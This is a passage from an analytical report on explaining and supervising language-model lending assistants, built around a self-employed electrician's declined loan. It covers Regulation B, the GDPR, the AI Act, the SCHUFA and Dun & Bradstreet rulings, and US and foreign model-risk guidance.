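A lender could avoid much of the work of testing explanations by using a decision method that people can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which applicants were given a wrong explanation.

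Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful variables, such as income and payment history, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well after careful preparation.

The loan study by AlMarri and colleagues partly supports this argument. They compared three language models with LightGBM, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, on records from the lending platform LendingClub. LightGBM scored 0.73 and the best language model 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining the two gave 0.70, so adding the language model did not improve on LightGBM alone.

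LightGBM had learned from over 300,000 past loans, while the language models, all small by current standards, had seen no examples. But a lender with plenty of records would have the same advantage. The bigger problem is that LightGBM isn't really interpretable, although the researchers call it transparent. They allowed up to 10,000 trees, and no officer could follow a decision through that many. The study shows that a lender may not need a language model to score structured data, but not that a rule an officer could follow would do as well.

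The most important reply to Rudin is that the electrician's file isn't structured data. It includes scanned tax returns and a letter about a shoulder injury, which someone or something has to read before any rule can apply. A clear, simple rule can also be a bad one. "Decline anyone with less than two years of stable income" is easy to follow, but it would exclude many self-employed people who would have repaid. Replacing the assistant with officers' judgment doesn't solve the problem either, because officers' explanations may also be unfaithful.

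These replies are good reasons to use a language model for reading but weaker reasons to let it decide, because the lender can test a bad rule, see what is wrong with it and change it.

### Letting the model read and a rule decide

A lender can combine the two by having the language model extract facts and a transparent rule make the recommendation. For the electrician, it could work like this:

1. The model copies her income for each year and lists every debt, with the lender's name, the monthly payment and the page where it appears.
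2. Software flags possible duplicates, such as two $310 payments to the same car lender, and an officer resolves them.
3. A rule calculates the debt ratio using both the two-year average and the latest year. It approves if both are within 40%, declines if both are over, and refers the file if they disagree.
4. Software writes the reasons from the rule's own calculation.

Her ratios are 37.7% and 45%, so the rule refers her to an officer, who can read the letter about her injury. If both ratios had been too high, the stated reason would have been faithful to the rule, and the lender could have calculated exactly how much income or how small a loan would have changed the result.

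Young describes a related method that translates a question into computer code and then runs the code. The solution provably follows from the translation, but the translation may be wrong. In lending, the extracted facts can also be wrong, though they are much easier to test than reasons because most have a single right answer, and an officer can check each one against the page it came from.

If the lender asks the model to extract her continuing income, the model makes the contested judgment before the rule runs, and the simple rule just hides that judgment. The model should instead copy the figures for 2024 and 2025 and leave the choice between them to the rule or an officer.

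The lender may also want a language model to turn the rule's output into a friendlier letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes a model that translates reasons it receives from one that works them out itself. The lender needs only translation, but it still has to compare the letter with the rule's output, because the model could add a reason the rule never used, such as a short credit history.

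## What explanation the affected customer is owed

If a US lender declines the electrician, it must tell her the main reasons. A European lender using the same assistant might also have to explain how the system used her data and, if she asked, have a person review her case. Only a detailed explanation would show her that the assistant counted her car payment twice.

### Specific, principal reasons

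In the US, the duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that turns down a consumer's application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty covers decisions by people and by software, so it applies when the lender turns down the electrician, whether or not an officer signs the decision.

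According to Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular*, Regulation B requires a lender's explanation to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score. Those statements are true of almost everyone a lender turns down, and they don't tell the electrician whether to borrow less, wait a year or correct an error.

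The principal reasons are those that counted most. Regulation B's official commentary sets no fixed number, but says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The reasons must therefore be faithful, so the letter can't cite the electrician's short credit history.

Regulation B comes with a sample notice that lists common reasons for the lender to tick, but a ticked reason can be false or inexact. "Limited credit experience" would be false for the electrician. If the assistant had declined her because it treated the shoulder injury as a sign that her income would fall again, the closest box would be "temporary or irregular employment". That isn't quite the reason, so the lender would have to write in the real one.

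"Excessive obligations in relation to income" is accurate, because the electrician's debt ratio did cause the decline. It probably also meets the US legal minimum, since the commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But it is unlikely to help her find the lender's mistake. She knows that she has debts and had a bad year, so she would probably accept this reason and never learn about the extra $310.

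### The withdrawn circular

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* in 2022. The circular concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a decline even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's list *Federal agency interpretation*.

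The circular was one of 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew at once. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the agency's grounds were that unlawful guidance had to be withdrawn and that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if it was needed to reduce the burden on firms. The CFPB could therefore withdraw the circular without deciding that it had misread the law. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the federal agency reads the rule, but the statute and the regulation still require them to give specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models.

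A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the sample notice if it doesn't accurately describe the real one. The requirement to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on either circular, but a lender should check whether 2023-03 is still in effect before citing it in its procedures, and check Regulation B for recent amendments.

### Earnest's drop-down menu

States can also act against lenders that give inaccurate reasons. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB's withdrawal, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used models to assess applications. The state's Attorney General alleged that some of Earnest's adverse action notices gave wrong or unspecific reasons (*In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

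According to the settlement, employees who declined an applicant by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that Earnest's models used, including some about the applicant's education. An employee whose real reason was missing picked another from the list. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. The file then went to an employee, who had to work out the reason without being able to see why the model had declined the application.

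At least at first, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, and few models are easier to follow. Evidently, an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends doesn't guarantee that letters will give the real reasons for a decline if those reasons come from a separate list. A lender that gives its assistant a fixed list of reasons has to make sure the list covers everything that can cause a decline, and to let officers write in any reason it omits.

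Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting and that each reason on every notice can be validated. A lender that let a language model recommend declines would struggle to meet the first requirement. It would be easier to meet for a lender that used the model only to read documents and let a rule make the recommendation. Testing a sample of notices before launch wouldn't satisfy the second requirement. The terms show what one enforcer accepted as a remedy, but they bind only Earnest, and Regulation B doesn't itself require interpretable models.

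The allegations also covered inconsistent decisions by Earnest's underwriters. Earnest's policy gave them a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. The Attorney General alleged that these and related practices, separately or together, were unfair or deceptive. The hypothetical lender's "reasonable estimate of continuing income" leaves a similar gap in guidance. The Massachusetts complaint was about human discretion, but an assistant that approves the electrician on one run and declines her on the next could be criticized for the same reason.

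### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the customer has explicitly consented. In both cases, the customer can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

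Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". She needs it to use her other rights, because she can't argue against a decision without knowing its basis.

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which raises the question of who made the decision. The German agency SCHUFA calculated such scores, while the banks that bought them decided whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it, in the wording quoted by Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German judges' statement that, in practice, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

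Without that ruling, a customer could have had no one to ask for an explanation. The bank made the decision but didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency, which did know, could say that it hadn't made any decision.

The electrician's case is slightly different, because the same lender uses the assistant and employs the credit officer. The ruling doesn't directly settle whether an officer's signature makes the electrician's decline a human decision, but it suggests looking at how much the officer relies on the recommendation. A low rate of overturned declines proves little, because the assistant may usually be right. The lender would learn more by adding files with known errors to the officers' work, as it does to measure how many mistakes they catch. If they sign off on nearly all of the wrong declines, it would be hard to argue that they are making the decisions.

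### What a useful explanation contains

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too weak. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

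The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information from Dun & Bradstreet didn't match the assessment behind the operator's refusal.

The CJEU held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, as in the US commentary. It must also let her understand which of her personal data the system used. If the company sends her a different result from the one it used, it must explain how it reached the one it used.

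An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal as the standard. It ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it, and that the company can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. A lender using a language model would therefore fail to meet this standard if it sent the electrician the model's full output and instructions without explaining them.

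For profiling like this, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to give the customer a counterfactual, which tells her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The CJEU addressed this suggestion to the Austrian court, and it isn't a rule for every case. A counterfactual alone might also leave out which data the system used.

The electrician could benefit even more from another part of Article 15, which entitles her to her personal data so that she can check it. The CJEU noted that this includes data a company generates about a person, such as a credit profile. On that reasoning, it should also include the list of debts that the assistant compiled from her documents. She would see the same $310 payment listed twice and could ask the lender to correct the list. This right doesn't depend on whether the decision was fully automated.

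Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the customer's right of access. A lender should therefore check that its contract with its model supplier allows this disclosure.

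### The AI Act and the date of Article 86

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in its Annex III. According to the leasing trade body Leaseurope, the list includes systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt. An assistant that recommends whether to lend to the electrician would almost certainly count as high-risk.

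Article 86 of the Act lets a person ask for an explanation when a firm makes a decision on the basis of such a system's output. The decision must significantly affect her, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so the lender couldn't avoid giving an explanation by pointing to the officer's review.

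*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk duties for systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the firms that supply and use them.

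Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new regulation neither amends nor mentions it. The regulation also keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so that date still applies to Article 86. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) similarly notes that dates haven't changed for obligations the amendments don't specifically address.

Even so, the electrician might not be able to use this right yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. A lender could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Her lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already part of the law.

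The lender has a better argument in Article 111(2), as amended. Under that provision, the Act applies to suppliers and users of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. A lender that launched its assistant in early 2027 and has not changed it since could claim to be exempt even after December 2027.

A customer would probably struggle to enforce Article 86 before then. A lender shouldn't count on the exemption for long, though, because providers often replace language models. The amended text doesn't specify whether a new version counts as a significant change of design, even though Han found that a new version can change decisions.

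Another EU law may give the electrician much the same protection sooner. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. These rights apply even if only part of the decision is automated. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

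### The electrician's letter under each standard

The table compares the three main duties.

| | Regulation B | GDPR Article 15 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any declined application | A solely automated decision, when the customer asks | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, when the customer asks |
| If an officer really decides | Still applies | She can still get her data, but may lose the explanation of the logic | Still applies |
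| What she must be told | The specific, principal reasons | Which of her data the system used, and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Must it be faithful? | Yes, to the factors the lender considered | Yes, to the procedure it applied | The wording suggests so |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Yes | Yes on paper, but probably hard to enforce |

The assistant used the electrician's two-year average income and counted her car payment twice. Suppose the officer signs the decline without noticing the error. The lender could then give the electrician any of four reasons for the decline.

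| Reason in the letter | Under Regulation B | Under the GDPR, if the decision counts as automated |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards" | Fails, because it isn't specific | Fails, because it explains nothing about her data |
| "Your credit history is too short" | Fails, because it played no part | Fails for the same reason |
| "Your debts are too high for your income" | Probably passes | Probably fails, because she can't tell which debts or which income |
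| "Your debt payments of $1,960 a month, including two car payments of $310, are 44.8% of your average income for 2024 and 2025. Our limit is 40%" | Passes | Probably passes, and a counterfactual would strengthen it |

The last letter takes no more effort to write than the third, because the lender's software already has the figures. It is also the only one that could let the electrician spot the mistake. But a faithful letter doesn't excuse a wrong decision, so if the officer notices the two car payments while checking the draft, the lender should reconsider the application before sending anything.

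Suppose that happens. The officer removes the duplicate, looks at the file again and decides to rely on her 2025 income alone, which the policy allows. Her ratio is then 45%, so he declines. The assistant's draft no longer describes the decision, so the letter has to give the officer's reason instead. In the US, it could say that her monthly debt payments are 45% of her 2025 income and that the limit is 40%.

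To satisfy Article 86, the lender would add that an AI system read her documents and recommended a decline, and that an officer corrected its figures and chose which year's income to use. It could also tell her that an income of $49,500 in 2025 would have changed the result, as would a smaller loan of about $9,750 over the same five years, if the monthly payment fell in proportion.

The lender owes her the reasons for its decision, but none of these laws clearly requires it to tell her that another officer might have averaged the two years and approved her. Telling her which year the lender relied on is still useful, because it shows her the judgment that decided her case and lets her argue that 2025 was unusual.

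### When a second run gives another reason

Suppose the lender declined the electrician because of her debt ratio. She asks for more detail, and an employee runs her file again. This time the assistant declines her because of her short credit history. The lender can't add that reason to its reply or use it to replace the first, because all three duties concern the original decision, which the second run had no part in. Sending her the new reason would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake of explaining a different result from the one that affected the customer. The lender has to answer from the stored record of the original run.

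The second reason doesn't prove the first was false, but it gives the lender cause to test the first by changing the debts in the file. If the test shows the ratio had little effect, the original letter was probably inaccurate and the lender should correct it.

A majority vote can make the letter harder to write. Suppose the model declined the application in three of five runs, and one of those declines came from the duplicated car payment. Without that error the vote would have gone the other way, so a letter that left out the payment would hide a deciding reason. But listing it would mean telling the customer that an error had decided her application. The lender should resolve the error, then make a new decision.

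If the second run approves her, the first letter can still be accurate, but a counterfactual in it may not be. "With an income of $49,500, you would have been approved" assumes that the assistant treats the same file the same way each time. If the lender tested that income in ten runs and got eight approvals, the statement would be wrong in two of them. The lender could quote a higher income at which all ten runs approve, but she would then be aiming for more than the policy requires.

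European law might require the lender to mention the randomness. If a random draw helped determine the customer's result, it was arguably part of the procedure "actually applied". This is an inference from the CJEU's wording, as the court didn't consider a system of this kind. Lenders probably wouldn't want to send that explanation, which is a good reason to find unstable files before launch and have officers decide them. The lender can then give the officer's recorded reasons in its letter.

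## What evidence bank supervisors ask for

The lender owes the electrician the reasons for one decision, but a bank supervisor wants evidence about the system behind thousands of decisions, including how the lender tested it and who had the power to object. In the United States, neither of the two main federal documents explains how a lender should test a language model. The banking agencies' guidance on models excludes generative AI, and the newest document on AI is a guide for examiners, the officials who inspect banks.

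The evidence supervisors ask for also depends on the lender's licence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. State agencies also license many lenders that aren't banks. The hypothetical lender could be any of these three types.

### Effective challenge in the 2011 guidance

*Model risk management* means a bank's practices for validating, documenting and monitoring the models it relies on. For 15 years, the US standard was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how many things would go wrong together under extreme stress, and nobody independent had challenged the results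 enough.

The guidance therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. At the lender, a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentive. An auditor who has never read a tax return lacks the competence to question the electrician's income. An analyst who finds the duplicated car payment lacks influence if nobody has to respond to the report. An LLM judge might also find the duplicate, but a person still needs the authority to delay the launch.

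Validation under the 2011 guidance had three parts. Validators checked whether the model's design suited its purpose, monitored the model in use, and compared its outputs with what later happened. They could also compare the outputs with a benchmark, which was another model or data source. The guidance warned that a difference from the benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. Lu and colleagues made much the same point 15 years later, when they graded analysts against each other.

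The guidance also asked for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, what it assumes and where it fails. A bank can write such documentation for a scorecard with 20 weights. For a language model, the bank can describe the instructions, the documents and the test results, but not how the model turned a particular file into a recommendation.

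### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, introduces the same guidance to national banks. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models, so a validation manual that still cites either is out of date.

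The new guidance covers much of what the old guidance did, including testing, validation, monitoring and models bought from vendors. But the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk. It contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC says it won't criticise a bank for not complying with it.

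Generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic and any fixed rules not based on such theories.

Oddly, the guidance may not cover any part of the design that is easiest to test and explain, in which a language model reads the documents and a rule makes the recommendation. The reading is out of scope because it uses generative AI. The debt ratio is also out of scope because it is simple arithmetic, and the 40% limit probably is too, as a fixed rule. The guidance would cover a statistical credit score if the lender added one.

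The agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Before settling its procedures, the lender should check whether the agencies have issued the request, because the questions would show what they are considering.

### Room for innovation or a gap

The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker. The article partly agrees, noting that banks were unsure how to apply guidance written for conventional statistical models to language models, and that this uncertainty slowed even careful projects.

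It objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. This matters most when several agents work together. The 2011 guidance gave each model an owner and an independent validator, but in a chain of agents each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread without a clear owner. Han found a related effect in which splitting one model into a chain of ten agents changed half of its decisions.

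A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), interprets the exclusion as an admission that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. It adds that avoiding AI also carries risks, for example when criminals use AI to attack a bank that can't yet use it for defence. It claims that validating such tools before deployment is "nearly impossible" because their behaviour changes afterwards.

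A lender can keep a lending assistant's model version, instructions and credit policy fixed, test that combination, and test again when the version changes. If a supplier won't let the lender stay on one version, that is a reason to choose another supplier.

The case for flexibility is strongest where mistakes do little harm. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. An assistant that helps staff search the credit policy might qualify, but one that recommends whether to lend the electrician $18,000 is harder to describe as low-risk.

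### The OCC's guide for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and lending assistants as well as more powerful systems. In May, the law firm Goodwin had interpreted an OCC report on banking risks as a sign that guidance was coming, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

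The framework describes what examiners may consider. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the framework creates no expectations for banks. The OCC doesn't even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The list below gives the framework's sixteen components and one way to apply each to the lending assistant.

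| Component | Possible application to the lending assistant |
|---|---|
| Defined purpose and permitted use | It may recommend a decision but not set the interest rate |
| Risk classification and criticality | A wrong approval matters more than a clumsy summary |
| Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | An officer signs every decline, but nobody checks approvals |
| Governance and accountability | A named executive answers for the assistant |
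| Model risk management extensions | Someone outside the project team repeats the main tests |
| Data governance | Staff can trace each income figure to a page |
| Privacy | The supplier can't reuse applicants' tax returns |
| Compliance | Decline letters give the reasons that counted |
| Third-party and vendor risk | The supplier gives notice before changing the model |
| Operational resilience | Officers can handle applications if the assistant fails |
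| Cybersecurity | Text hidden in a bank statement can't give the assistant orders |
| Performance monitoring | The lender tracks decision flips and overturned recommendations |
| Testing | The test files include self-employed applicants |
| Documentation and auditability | An auditor can replay the electrician's decision |
| Internal audit and independent challenge | Auditors examine the test evidence and can object |
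| Reporting and transparency | Senior managers learn of errors and affected customers |

The OCC's main principle is that stronger controls may be appropriate where failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) adds that riskier uses may need tighter limits on autonomy or more direct human oversight.

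The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human is "in the loop" when a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, and "on the loop" when a person monitors the system and can intervene. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and kept a human in the loop, who reviewed, edited and approved it. The hypothetical lender has a human in the loop for declines but neither kind of oversight for approvals. An examiner who started from the consequences of mistakes would probably ask about approvals first.

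### Explainability, variation and rare failures

A bank may use several factors in the framework to classify a system's risk, including explainability, how much harm a decision can do and whether anyone can reverse it. According to the framework, a system's complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. Morrison Foerster notes that the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

The OCC addresses variation more directly than the earlier guidance did. A bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates a system to the system's "non-determinism", its tendency to give different outputs for the same input. When monitoring a system in use, the bank may set alarm thresholds based on the variability it expects.

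Suppose 3% of files got a different decision on a second run in the lender's test, and the lender accepted this rate. If it reruns 500 recent files each month, it should expect about 15 changed decisions, though the number will usually vary between 8 and 22 by chance. An alarm set to go off at the first change would therefore sound every month, but 30 changes would be a good reason to investigate. This calculation assumes that each month's files are like those in the test. If the lender had just started lending to more self-employed people, the rate could rise without any change in the model.

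Variation can be expected and still be unacceptable to the applicant. The lender uses the monitoring threshold to check whether the assistant has changed since approval, and the pass mark to judge whether it should have been approved at all. An assistant whose flip rate was too high from the start could stay within the monitoring threshold every month.

The framework covers rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A test with 600 approvals can easily miss such an event, so an examiner may also want to see the automatic checks the lender runs on every file.

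The OCC says the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing depend on how much is at stake. It does not specify a number of cases, runs or raters. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what data and actions it has access to, and when a person must review its work. The bank's data governance may also cover the prompts, outputs and logs that the system creates, but replaying the electrician's decision requires a fuller record.

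None of the sixteen components covers disagreement between qualified people, so the lender would have to raise the issue itself, perhaps when explaining its tests. An examiner who sees "94% accuracy" may reasonably ask whose decisions the lender counted as correct, and the lender should be able to show how often its officers agreed.

### "The guidance excludes generative AI, so no validation is expected"

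A vendor or an impatient project manager could make this argument. Its premise about SR 26-2 is true, but its conclusion follows only if the lender had no other reason to validate anything.

In a sentence from the guidance that American Banker quotes, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine appropriate controls for tools it doesn't cover. Banks can choose the controls, but the agencies assume they will have some.

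Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they decline an application, and a lender can't know whether the assistant's reasons are accurate without testing them. The regulation also requires lenders to keep an application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. If an officer relied on the assistant's summary, the lender probably has to keep that too.

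Schroeder reports that US regulators have asked banks how they use advanced models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them. An unnamed source in The Daily Record (2026) said in June 2026 that AI came up in every bank examination, although regulators weren't yet being prescriptive. The OCC expects banks to operate safely and lawfully whether the technology is old or new, according to Newsroom America.

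US banking guidance doesn't require any particular method of validating a language model. A bank that runs each test file once instead of ten times hasn't departed from SR 26-2 or Bulletin 2026-54, but it does have to defend that choice if an examiner asks how it knows that the decision about the electrician wasn't due to chance.

Schroeder observes that banks typically follow guidance closely even though it isn't legally binding. That is a better reason to take guidance seriously than its legal status, which critics of the exclusion can overstate. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found the 2011 guidance to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, and concludes that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation" whatever its label. But that Act determines which agency statements must go to Congress,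 and its definition of a rule includes policy statements that bind nobody, so the finding doesn't show that the guidance was binding.

### State examiners

For many lenders, state agencies matter more than the OCC. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors announced a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to its release on Targeted News Service. The resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far below the $30 billion level at which SR 26-2 is expected to be most relevant.

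If the hypothetical lender isn't a bank, this is probably the closest thing it has to a list of what an examiner will want to see. It would be sensible to answer the questions before launch, while the people who built and tested the assistant still remember why they made each choice.

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. He thinks they can do much of this work without new rules. Under the principle of effective challenge, for example, an examiner can ask who tried to prove the lending assistant wrong, what they found and what the lender changed as a result. These questions apply to language models as well as to scorecards. Existing methods are less helpful for deciding how many runs are enough or whether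 a written reason is faithful.

### Trading explainability against performance

*Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), examines what supervisors should do about models that nobody can fully explain. Existing guidance on model risk usually assumes that a bank can understand its models. The paper warns that techniques for explaining complex models, such as SHAP, can be inaccurate and unstable, so a bank may formally comply with the guidance while giving a false explanation.

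It proposes that supervisors let banks accept less explainability for better performance, provided they assess the risks and introduce adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, a supervisor could restrict complex AI to certain types of exposure. It could also set an output floor, a minimum amount of capital that applies however low the model's estimate is. The paper adds that supervisors need staff who can judge what banks submit.

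An output floor works because it limits the damage from a model's mistakes without anyone having to understand them. The lender could similarly cap the size of loans that the assistant may approve without an officer. But the cap would protect only the lender. If the assistant declines the electrician because it counted a car payment twice, better average performance doesn't give her an accurate reason, and a supervisor can't waive her legal right to one.

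Giving up explainability is also justified only if the opaque model performs better. In the loan study by AlMarri and colleagues, a language model predicted repayment less accurately than a conventional one, so a bank using it would give up explainability without gaining accuracy. Before asking a supervisor to accept an opaque model, a lender should compare it with the best interpretable model on the same files.

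Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting Comptroller until early 2025, has argued that explainability should focus on decisions. The electrician would then learn which facts determined her result and what would have changed it, which is more useful to her than an account of the model's internal calculations. An examiner could also test this kind of explanation without access to the supplier's model.

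A lender may accept a good justification, such as the electrician's 2025 debt ratio, even though the assistant used a different income. A decision-focused explanation must also pass a test of faithfulness to what the assistant did before it counts as good evidence.

### Records and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties covering some of these subjects. For credit assessment systems, the duties start in December 2027. The Act divides them between the provider that supplies a high-risk system and the deployer that uses it. A lender that builds its own assistant may be both provider and deployer.

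Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law requires. A log could be enough for identifying risks and monitoring but lack the detail needed to replay a single decision. It might show that an assistant searched the credit policy at 10:42 but not which passages it found.

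The transparency duty in Article 13 mainly benefits the deployer, here the lender. The provider must design the system so that the lender can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limitations. The electrician's right to an explanation comes from other provisions.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble the competence and influence needed for effective challenge, but they apply to the officer who handles the electrician's file as well as to the team that validates the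 assistant. Adding files with known errors to the officers' work would help show whether they catch mistakes in practice.

The Act also addresses variation, but only in general terms. Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout its life. Steady average performance might seem to satisfy this even if individual decisions kept changing, so the lender should also measure how often they change.

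### The UK and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority covers model risk in Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a system that produces "approve" or a written summary can fall within it. The US definition requires a quantitative estimate and also excludes generative AI.

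Under the statement, banks are expected to have independent validation that provides "effective challenge". They may count poor explainability towards a model's complexity, which can place the model in a higher risk tier. Many consumer lenders fall outside the statement's scope and answer to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) instead. In 2025, the FCA said it didn't plan new rules specifically for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

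In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, explicitly including their use of generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. They would base their controls on that assessment, including testing, explainability, human oversight and monitoring. The authority proposed a 12-month transition. Lenders in Singapore should check the final text and its starting date.

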